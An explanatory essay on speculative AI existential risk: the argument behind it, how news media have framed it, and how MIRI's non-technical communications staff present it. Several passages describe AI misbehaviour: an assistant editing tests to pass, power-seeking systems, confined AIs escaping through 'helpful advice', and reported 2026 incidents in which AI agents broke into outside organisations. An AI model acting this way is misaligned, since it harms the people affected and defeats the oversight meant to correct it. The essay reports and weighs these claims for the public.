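# Explaining speculative AI risks to the public, and the non-technical staff who do it

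## What are speculative AI risks, and how did warnings about them reach the public?

A speculative AI risk is a harm from artificial intelligence (AI) that has not happened on the scale people fear. The case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning, forecasts and early signs, because there is no record of past cases. Human extinction is the extreme example. Several of the scientists who created modern AI and the heads of some companies that sell it think extinction is a real possibility. Other researchers think the subject distracts from harm AI already does. For decades the disagreement stayed mostly among mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Now newspapers, books, videos and open letters bring it to people with no background in the field. Many of the people explaining it are writers, editors, producers and press officers who do no research or engineering.

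### The vocabulary

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI systems that took over most office work and most scientific research within a couple of decades would qualify. The term doesn't imply that the systems are dangerous or smarter than people.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would have the same margin over biologists, generals, programmers and salespeople. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that because designing machines is a mental task, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".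 AI companies now call the process recursive self-improvement.

The *singularity* is the supposed point after which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to run into an "opaque wall across the future". They could no longer set a plausible story beyond a certain date, because the characters who mattered would be smarter than the author.

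An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People often leave out the second half of that definition when they repeat it. If machines permanently took over every important decision against people's wishes, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild.

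*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The standard example is the "paperclip maximizer", a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It destroys humanity without malice, because people are in its way or are made of useful atoms. An example closer to current practice is a programming assistant that was rewarded in training for passing tests and learns to edit the tests.

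*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Two more estimates appear in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. The figures are similar, but they cover different outcomes over periods ranging from three to thirty years.

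### The core argument, and where people attack it

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the case in six premises. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which lists counterarguments beside each argument, opens with a shorter version. Combined, the two versions come to roughly five steps.

1. *Companies will be able to build very capable AI that pursues goals, and will have strong reasons to do so.* Carlsmith has in mind systems that beat the best people at work that brings power (science, military strategy, persuasion), that make plans, and that understand what having power would do for those plans. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans to clever humans to machines. Any system solves some problems well and others badly, and it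 can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than that. This seems right as far as the word goes. The point about experiments is separate, and it bears mainly on speed: a machine that has to wait for laboratory results can't race ahead overnight in the sciences that depend on them.

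2. *Giving such systems the right goals will be much harder than giving them goals that look right.* Developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line. They adjust a network over and over until its behaviour is what they want, without understanding the mechanism that results, and good behaviour in tests is compatible with more than one underlying goal. The main objection is simply that nobody has shown that AI will tend to have goals that are bad for people. Carlsmith grants part of this. Advocates like to compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species. He points out that chimpanzees never steered human evolution, whereas people control many aspects of how they train AI.

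3. *Some misaligned systems will seek power.* Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them whatever it ultimately wants. This is what separates the worry from ordinary industrial accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith writes, but it isn't trying to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, reject the picture of AI as an agent with a stake in its own future. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect its large economic effects to take decades. They also call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

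4. *This power-seeking will add up to a permanent loss of human control.* Here the objections come from history and zoology. There are many forms of power, and greater competence may not beat all the others. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. Companies are more competent than any single person and people still keep them in check, partly by making them compete, which might work for AI systems too. On the other side, Vinge thought physical confinement hopeless. He asked readers to imagine living locked in a house, with limited contact with the outside, while their captors thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely hit on some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

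5. *Losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe.* Most people who accept the first four steps accept this one, but it is still a separate claim. Powerful countries have mostly not wiped out weaker ones, as AI Impacts notes, and most colonised countries eventually regained independence. Nor does Carlsmith assume that humans ought always to keep power. His concern is with systems that take it from them.

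Carlsmith assigned a rough probability to each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to above 10%. The structure of the argument helps explain why he called the original estimate "highly-unstable". Six premises at 60% each multiply to just under 5%, while six at 70% give almost 12%. So someone can find every premise more likely than not and still think the conclusion improbable, and a modest change in each probability can more than double the result. Communicators who present the steps as a story, with each event leading naturally to the next, tend to obscure both points.

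AI could also lead to disaster without having misaligned goals or seeking power. A terrorist group might, for example, use an obedient AI system to design a virus. AI Impacts lists nine arguments besides the central argument, but several are the same scenario described in different terms, so the ten are not all independent reasons for worry.

### The dispute over the word "speculative"

Critics use "speculative" to describe claims without evidence. In March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Kapoor and Narayanan responded in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They paired each "speculative harm" in the letter with a "real harm" they thought it hid. Instead of floods of machine-made propaganda, they pointed to people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft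 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. Instead of the end of all jobs, they pointed to companies using artists' work without paying for it, and instead of nonhuman minds that replace humanity, to security holes in existing chatbots. Critics who use "speculative" this way are also complaining that attention is limited and that imagined harms are taking it from actual ones.

Advocates who accept the word "speculative" use it for a claim that people have to judge before the evidence is complete, because the evidence would be complete only after the catastrophe had happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues this with an example from safety engineering. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. The paper adds that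 the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries spent decades asking for more evidence to delay regulation.

The shuttle example supports the advocates less than it first appears to, because the engineers who objected to the last launch had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. That was physical evidence of the fault they feared, and it is stronger than a chain of premises about future machines. Still, the critics don't insist on waiting for proof. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that existential risks are "necessarily somewhat speculative", since concrete evidence may come too late to be of use. But they argue that governments have to choose among dangers, and that nobody expects them to prepare for an alien invasion. The two sides disagree about how far reasoning can replace observed cases when the remedy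 is expensive.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) examined the conditions for catastrophe (sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction) and found no instance of any of them. Critics could still point to this lack of examples at the end of 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into outside organisations during testing. People have now observed AI systems going beyond their assigned task in ways that earlier writers could only predict. The incidents do not show whether such behaviour could ever grow into a lasting loss of human control, because nobody has yet seen an AI system hold on to power against people determined to take it back.

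Commentators soon disagreed again about the word "speculative". The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*, a Hong Kong editorial, cited the break-ins as one reason the danger was "no longer speculative". Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* also took the Hugging Face attack seriously, as a glimpse of what people fear, but still called the fear of extinction speculation "for now". Big Technology's view fits the evidence better. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers also pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails beforehand.

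### Sixty years of warnings

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, but the usual starting point is Good's 1965 paper, which was only partly a warning. Good opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and expressed his worry in a proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1993 Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then optimistic about such machines, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the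 human race. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, disputed the priority but agreed that the risk "went mainstream" that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in October the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. In September 2026 Anthropic employees publicly warned of extinction, and within days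 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 11 November Hinton said he would pass on to government leaders Christiano's warning that AI could take over within eighteen months. On 30 November, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

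Over this period, the people giving the warnings have shifted from outside academics to those who run the training, and the dates they predict have become nearer. Such predictions have a poor record so far. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so his prediction could still prove right.

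### Four terms for studying the warnings

Researchers and campaigners use a few terms when they study how such warnings affect audiences. *Framing* is presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out more than others, as when one editor presents the Hugging Face attack as a computer-security story and another presents it as a rehearsal for losing control of AI. *Salience* is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, which is separate from what they believe about it. A voter may think AI could end humanity and still choose a candidate based on rents. In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly give respondents different texts and compare their answers. In *message testing*, a campaign tries several messages on a sample of people to see which they find most compelling. The winning message may not change anyone's mind, since people often find a message compelling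 because they already agree with it.

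## How have news media framed the singularity and AI catastrophe?

On 11 January 2011, *All Things Considered*, a news programme on the American public-radio network NPR, aired a short report on the singularity that included interviews with Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute. The report opened with HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The reporter then quoted *The Terminator* and immediately told listeners that people at the institute hate it when you quote the film.

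arundelo (2011), in *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*, opened a discussion of the broadcast on LessWrong, a forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote. One commenter thought NPR had taken the idea more seriously than earlier reporters had, and was glad to hear that mainstream AI researchers were starting to consider the dangers. The same person cringed at the programme's one quotation from Yudkowsky, because it contained the phrase "intergalactic civilization". Another objected that a charity hoping to impress academics should not have "Singularity" in its name, but suspected that the general public would rather hear about the galaxy. Others wanted the institute to begin with dangers people already recognised, such as mass unemployment or cyberattacks, and one worried that talk of the end of the world would make listeners picture tinfoil hats. These were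 a handful of sympathisers, so their comments are weak evidence of what ordinary listeners thought. But people close to the institute could already see that the phrases that got them attention might cost them respect.

NPR's title, "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention", echoes Good's 1965 paper. In a passage that Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", meaning that the machine would do the inventing from then on, provided people could control it. Without the rest of the sentence, "last invention" sounds like a prediction of humanity's end. James Barrat titled his 2013 book *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*.

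Broadcasters also felt they had to defend the credibility of people worried about AI. Miller (2013), in *Our Final Invention?*, interviewed Barrat for KCRW, a Californian radio station, which called these people "worrywarts" but said they "aren't cranks". As evidence, it cited Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Martin Rees, a senior British scientist. This reassurance is only necessary if the audience is likely to assume that they are cranks, and listing eminent people doesn't help listeners judge the argument for themselves.

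News stories about AI risk repeatedly referred to science fiction films. In On the Media's *Our Future with Technology*, a live radio show, the presenters played HAL refusing to open the pod bay doors and then a clip from *The Terminator*. Even reassuring stories referred to such films. Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, a New York Times report linked to a robotics contest, began with malevolent film robots. He wrote that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced alarm about self-aware machines out to harm humanity.

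This poorly represents the argument of Carlsmith and others, which doesn't depend on an AI having self-awareness, malice or a robot body. So a reader who learns that robots still move clumsily has learned very little about the risk.

### What researchers counted before ChatGPT

In a content analysis, researchers sample articles and record which features each one has, so they can count how often each feature appears. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) sampled 399 articles that mentioned AI in five newspapers (USA Today, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and The Washington Post) between January 2009 and September 2018. They sampled each newspaper and year in proportion to its output, so well over half the sample came from The New York Times.

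Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, threats of 34 (about 9%) and science fiction of 15. About 53% of the articles mentioned a benefit of AI and 48% a risk, most often that the technology didn't work well, would take jobs or would invade privacy. Chuan and her colleagues also graded how specifically each article discussed a risk. Writers were fairly specific about misuse and lost jobs but gave little detail about threats to human existence. That would make sense if reporters got the idea from films and famous people, since neither explains how AI would cause such a catastrophe.

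In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to group 3,098 articles by vocabulary. The articles appeared in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. The software produced 14 clusters, which the researchers labelled as frames. The largest, "Robots in Culture", had 691 articles, and its typical words included "fiction", "story" and "novel". Over the decade, coverage spread from research and culture to commerce, medicine, labour and politics. The number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

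The tone also became more critical. Nguyen and Hekman searched for four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. More than half the articles mentioned at least one, most often biased data. The study had no category for extinction or loss of control, so its figures don't show how often articles mentioned those risks.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT, so the findings don't describe present coverage despite the study's publication date. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Grand promises were rarer than complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier ones. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence,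 and only five mentioned massive job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and the writers who used them mostly did so to criticise them.

These results agree with the wider literature. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, the director of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, describes a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues. The review found that AI coverage had increased sharply, was mostly positive and emphasised economics. Nielsen writes that many computer scientists complain in private that news stories are relentlessly negative and focus obsessively on killer robots, but the counts from before ChatGPT give almost no support to this complaint.

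### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

AI news surged in 2023, and some of it was very dark. The technology researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the period an "AI panic", collects examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the main AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Time printed "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. Another outlet told readers they could go extinct when "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" rose up like the Terminator. Weiss-Blatt also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI.

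Vicsek and colleagues note that there was so much coverage after ChatGPT that most researchers analysed only headlines or parts of articles. Some of those studies found more emphasis on risk than before, and one found that positive coverage still dominated. Headlines can be a poor measure of coverage, because an article under an alarming headline may spend most of its length on something milder.

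João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes both letters of 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found little of the simple boosterism that critics of journalism describe. Writers tended to present AI as unavoidable but left open where it would lead. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology, and journalists both narrate the struggle and take part in it.

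All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. The signatories of the May 2023 statement had made the nuclear comparison themselves, so reporters probably took some of it directly from them. Magalhães still holds journalists responsible. He argues that they served the interests of the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more coverage to people who want to resist it.

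The largest count of AI harms described in the news comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and retrieved the text of 42,853. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify and categorize the harms each article described. It found harms in 16,312 articles, many of which described several.

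| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, toxic speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 7% of the articles that reported a harm, and in roughly 2.8% of all the AI articles. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa.

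GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample into categories that were plainly wrong, and the researchers analysed only six of their twelve categories because it handled the others badly. Existential risk came fifth among those six, so it could rank lower among all the risks in the news. The researchers kept a category only if the model caught at least 70% of the harms that belonged in it. If it missed the full 30% of existential harms and put no other harms in that category by mistake, the existential share would be about 10%, still far below the share for jobs and elections.

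Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles on harms compared with 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covers six countries over the same period and looks more closely at American outlets. It includes extinction in a broader category on the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Within that category, left-leaning outlets described unreliable chatbots with guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or taking control of civilisation.

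Right-leaning American outlets gave far more space to misuse and bias than to extinction. Their coverage included complaints that the government was using AI to suppress conservative opinion and that chatbots were skewed against conservatives. This doesn't suggest that the American right mainly fears extinction, and these outlets supplied under 6% of the American articles. The two studies draw on the same news database, so they don't independently confirm each other.

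### Are the media full of doom?

The claim is wrong about the average article on AI. But people who make it are usually remembering particular front pages, and there are several ways such front pages can appear even when the average is low.

Allaham and colleagues identified 163,314 suitable articles for their 27-country study but could retrieve only about a quarter of them, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. If the missing articles resembled the rest, the outlets published around 4,500 articles over 34 months that raised existential risk, or more than four a day. Someone looking for such stories could have found new ones every day without noticing the much larger number of articles about product launches and copyright.

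A count also gives every article the same weight, though some are read far more than others. A Guardian journalist reported in mid-2023, in a post he later deleted, that the paper's piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. The author of a Financial Times essay on the race to "God-like AI" said it was the most-read story on the paper's site the day it appeared. If every article about existential risk drew five times the readers of other AI articles, the 2.8% of articles on that subject would account for about 12% of the reading. This is only an illustration, because the multiplier comes from a single pair of articles, but the gap between what newspapers print and what people read could plausibly be that large.

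The 27-country average combines the quiet months of 2022 with the spring of 2023, and Allaham and colleagues give no monthly breakdown. Existential risk could have filled a much larger share of the news for a few weeks without changing the average much. Someone who formed an impression of AI coverage in June 2023 may have been right about that month.

None of these counts includes articles published after October 2024, so they don't cover how reporters handled the break-ins of July 2026 or the warnings that September, when both the incidents and the forecasts came from people inside the companies. The share of coverage about catastrophe may well be higher now, but confirming that would take a new count.

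### What shapes a story

Much news coverage of AI is about companies and uses them as sources. Nielsen describes a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60% of articles concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Chuan and colleagues found people from companies in 65% of the American articles they studied and scientists in 29%.

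Vicsek and colleagues tested how much this matters by checking whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI system being covered, including university researchers describing their own work. Of the 52 articles that quoted only such people, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted none. Some of that difference must come from the choice of subject, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the people launching it. Reporters can also add criticism of their own, which is why 38% of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised drawbacks. At The Wall Street Journal, the figure was 7%.

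This dependence on companies probably helps explain the change in 2023. Reporters had written cheerful business news when executives talked about products, and they passed on the warnings when some of the same executives began to talk about extinction. Some critics regard these warnings as a form of advertising. Activists had much less access to the press, appearing in only eight of the 208 articles that Vicsek and her colleagues examined, and seven of those eight were mainly critical.

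A few reporters also have a great deal of influence. Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 authors, but Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 of the articles, for Wired and The New York Times. If a reporter that prolific regularly calls one expert and not another, many readers will assume that experts in general share that person's view.

Editors then choose a headline and a picture, which are often all that a passing reader sees. Nielsen notes that they can still use images of the Terminator. Benj Edwards, who covers AI for Ars Technica, told Weiss-Blatt that audiences have grown up with films about AI taking over and are primed to expect it. Readers therefore understand the picture quickly, but it suggests a malicious AI with a metal body, and the argument for catastrophe depends on neither malice nor a body.

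Researchers increasingly treat AI hype as a feature of the news business as a whole. *AI Hype in Journalism Visibility, Power, and the Politics of Media Narratives* (2026), which introduces a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, traces hype to the norms of journalism, the algorithms of digital media and the standing of technical experts. A related study, which the University of Massachusetts Amherst summarises, uses the term "attentional hype" for creating the impression that something is especially important. Its authors found that some news organisations take up such subjects to look forward-thinking. Stories about extinction can serve that purpose as well as stories about miracle cures.

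### The dispute over donors

Weiss-Blatt offers a different explanation for the panic in Freethink, where she argues that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the two overlapping movements behind many of them. Rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing, try to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists try to direct charity to wherever it will do the most good, and many concluded that reducing even a small chance of extinction deserves a great deal of money. She holds three major donors, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She asks journalists who report a prediction of catastrophe to tell readers who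 made it, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work.

Some people in these movements openly acknowledge their influence, though they describe it as persuasion. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. His account weakens the defence that company heads and campaigners came to share the same worry independently, but it also means that money can't be the whole explanation, because the leaders of very rich companies don't depend on charitable grants.

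The journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed gave reasons for alarming AI coverage that would apply even without donor funding. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that much of the purpose of news is to hold people to account, which congratulating a company doesn't do. Karen Hao, then at The Wall Street Journal, thought AI produces more extreme feelings than social media did because its implications are more extreme, and that the long-term fears grow out of real present harms. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker pointed to the attention people give to threats.

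Weiss-Blatt's request for disclosure still seems right. Readers should know if a think-tank exists because its founder fears extinction, or if an optimist owns shares in an AI company. The companies need at least as much scrutiny, since reporters quote them far more often and they have more money at stake. Weiss-Blatt concentrates on the pessimists because, she argues, optimists build things while pessimists try to stop them, but that isn't a reason to ask only one side who funds it. Her evidence also concerns campaigners and experts. A grant towards a reporter's salary would create a more direct conflict, because readers expect an expert to have a view but don't expect a reporter to be funded by someone who has one.

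Reporters who describe the movements often compare them to religion. Weiss-Blatt quotes a line from the Vox podcast *Good Robot*: "I don't think it's a cult, but it's a religion." The reasoning is that most religions have ideas about how the world ends and how people must prepare. The comparison may help a newcomer understand the group's intensity, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true and gives listeners an excuse not to check.

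She also accuses campaigners of changing their vocabulary when the mood changed, from "human extinction" to "catastrophic dual-use" and "national security". In 2011, after the NPR broadcast, a LessWrong commenter had proposed something very similar, suggesting that the institute be presented as protection against dangerous technologies and associated with people who worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

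## What do writers and other non-technical staff do in AI organisations?

Non-technical staff at AI organisations may edit a warning about AI before it reaches a reporter, by cutting it, reordering it or asking what a term means. MIRI has published a fair amount about how its staff do this. In 2024 it put policy and communications ahead of technical research because it had concluded that the research was unlikely to succeed in time. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* explains the new work, which aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

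Gretta Duleba wrote the strategy a year after joining as communications manager. According to The Org's *Gretta Duleba*, she previously ran a psychotherapy practice for analytical and technical people, and before that managed engineers at Google. People in non-technical jobs can therefore have technical backgrounds.

### From a plan to a published book

Duleba's plan included "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. The book became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

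MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. Many of them can't check a technical argument, so MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers they turn to, particularly those with experience in national security. It wanted to reach the general public because elected politicians try to please voters. Duleba expected most of the material for these readers to be introductory. MIRI would also keep writing for technical experts, partly so that competent readers would hold its claims to a high standard.

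MIRI uses the term "rock" content for books, essays and web pages that should stay useful for years. "Wave" content follows the news and appears mostly on social media and in interviews. Ideally, someone hears about MIRI on a talk show, looks up the book, and then subscribes to a newsletter that keeps reminding them of the subject. Duleba's team mapped this cycle to find where people were dropping out, and decided to start with the rock content. That order makes sense for an argument with so many steps, because an interview that makes someone curious is largely wasted if there is nothing good to read afterwards.

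*Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* (Howe, 2024) describes how the communications staff at MIRI write. Mitch Howe had joined six months earlier, after nineteen years as a teacher, most recently of high-school English. He mentions, without naming them, a few medium-to-large projects that he and the other communications staff were writing with the senior team. The writers followed strict rules. They stated only what they believed, labelled their conjectures, and didn't use arguments they knew to be weak, even if they would persuade readers. They asked for exactly the policy they wanted, rather than asking for more and bargaining down, and avoided phrases that might make readers think about party politics.

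These rules made the work slow. Howe admitted that MIRI's public output over those six months was disappointing, and blamed standards so high that the team struggled to meet them. The team was also looking for trial readers among its intended audiences, which is sensible because a specialist is a poor judge of what a politician's aide will find hard to understand.

MIRI later explained in a hiring notice that its whole communications team had worked towards the book's launch in 2025 and set aside some other work. The team also helped the authors, Yudkowsky and Soares, assemble the online supplement. MIRI doesn't say how much of the book's own wording, if any, came from communications staff. Moving the complications online kept the book short, but readers who never open the supplement get the conclusion without many of the qualifications.

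### Plain words and exact ones

Howe wrote that the whole team was struggling to apply its standards to writing for people who won't work through dense, precise terminology. Making the prose livelier creates another problem, because readers associate lively prose with marketing. He feared they would discount a well-written warning and look for motives that weren't there.

An exchange under his post shows how much a short sentence can leave out. One commenter complained that "if we build it we all die" exaggerates what anyone knows. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the sentence could be true even if alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) isn't hard, as long as companies are on course to build superintelligence before they have solved it. Another reader pointed out that the sentence is false if AI turns out to have good goals by default. Even with a misaligned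 superintelligence in full control, this reader thought "we all die" had a 25–50% chance of being a good description. The employee accepted the point about good goals and edited their reply.

So the seven-word version rests on two unstated assumptions, one about timing and one about what the machine would do once it had won. A title is too short to include both, but a writer who has followed the exchange at least knows they are missing.

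Howe also described MIRI as "barely in the persuasion business", since it presents the facts as it understands them and expects readers to find its proposals logical. That description is hard to reconcile with MIRI's aim of convincing governments to shut down an industry. He gave a better answer when a reader asked for advice, suggesting that communicating the truth should stay dispassionate but that getting people to act on it probably requires some human warmth. Staff were still debating how much warmth to allow.

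### Refusing to be diplomatic

Several people had advised Duleba to make MIRI less bold. They told her to build up credibility, stay within the range of opinions that politicians already take seriously, and not risk that credibility by being weird. She rejected the advice but accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a time.

She argued partly that plenty of organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but publish a watered-down version. If so, one blunt organisation adds more than another cautious one would. She also argued that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them. This is less convincing, because bluntness can also be used to manipulate people, as plenty of salesmen do. Her main argument was about how much to ask of legislators, who compromise by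 habit. MIRI thinks a compromise on superintelligence would fail, so it wants them to understand the whole danger before they start bargaining. People who accept MIRI's estimate of the danger will probably find this persuasive, but for someone who thinks the risk is 5%, a compromise may be appropriate.

The commenter who disliked "we all die" thought MIRI would be more credible if it simply reported that experts disagree, since a wide spread of estimates is alarming enough. The employee answered that MIRI speaks for itself and has never claimed to represent a consensus. That is a fair defence of MIRI's honesty, but readers still have to find out elsewhere that many experts are much less certain.

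### The team in 2026

MIRI intended 2026 to be a year of "ambitious experimentation". It planned to hire two to eight people within three months, for roles including a social media manager, someone to build a network of journalists and video makers, an analyst to track which messages work, staff writers and a managing editor. Most salaries would be between $80,000 and $160,000. In the job notice, MIRI also invited any national media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch.

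Applicants could read a description of an imaginary team meeting. One person has the newsletter ready, with an update from the governance researchers. Another is handling a television script, a funding pitch for a series of TikToks and a collaboration with a well-known YouTuber. A writer has spent the week cutting a technical document to 66% of its length. Somebody else, working with the research group Palisade, has tried half a dozen metaphors for a point that often confuses people and found the one that "seems to click with people best".

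In 2024 Howe had listed not chasing applause among the team's rules. Testing metaphors to see what clicks comes close to chasing applause, because the metaphor people like best may not be the most accurate one. In the imagined meeting, the winning metaphor goes to two senior people, Soares and Malo Bourgon, but someone suggests posting it from MIRI's account in the meantime, so a bad metaphor could circulate before either of them objected. The motto had also changed, from an apology for being slow to "move fast and make things". Real meetings may not go like this, but MIRI chose the example to show applicants what it wanted.

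The MIRI profile *Mitchell Howe* lists Howe as lead media analyst. He monitors what the public understands about AI and how well MIRI's messages work, and he still writes and edits. The staff come from varied backgrounds. Two communications generalists came from education technology and from social-science research and journalism, according to MIRI's *Tobias Martin* and *Stefan Mitikj*.

It is less clear who led them in 2026. The Org lists Duleba as communications manager, but *MIRI Comms is hiring*, the LessWrong version of the hiring notice, directs questions to a colleague called Duncan. MIRI was also advertising for a "core comms manager" to handle the website, blog, inboxes and existing social media accounts.

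### What a writer adds, and what a writer can get wrong

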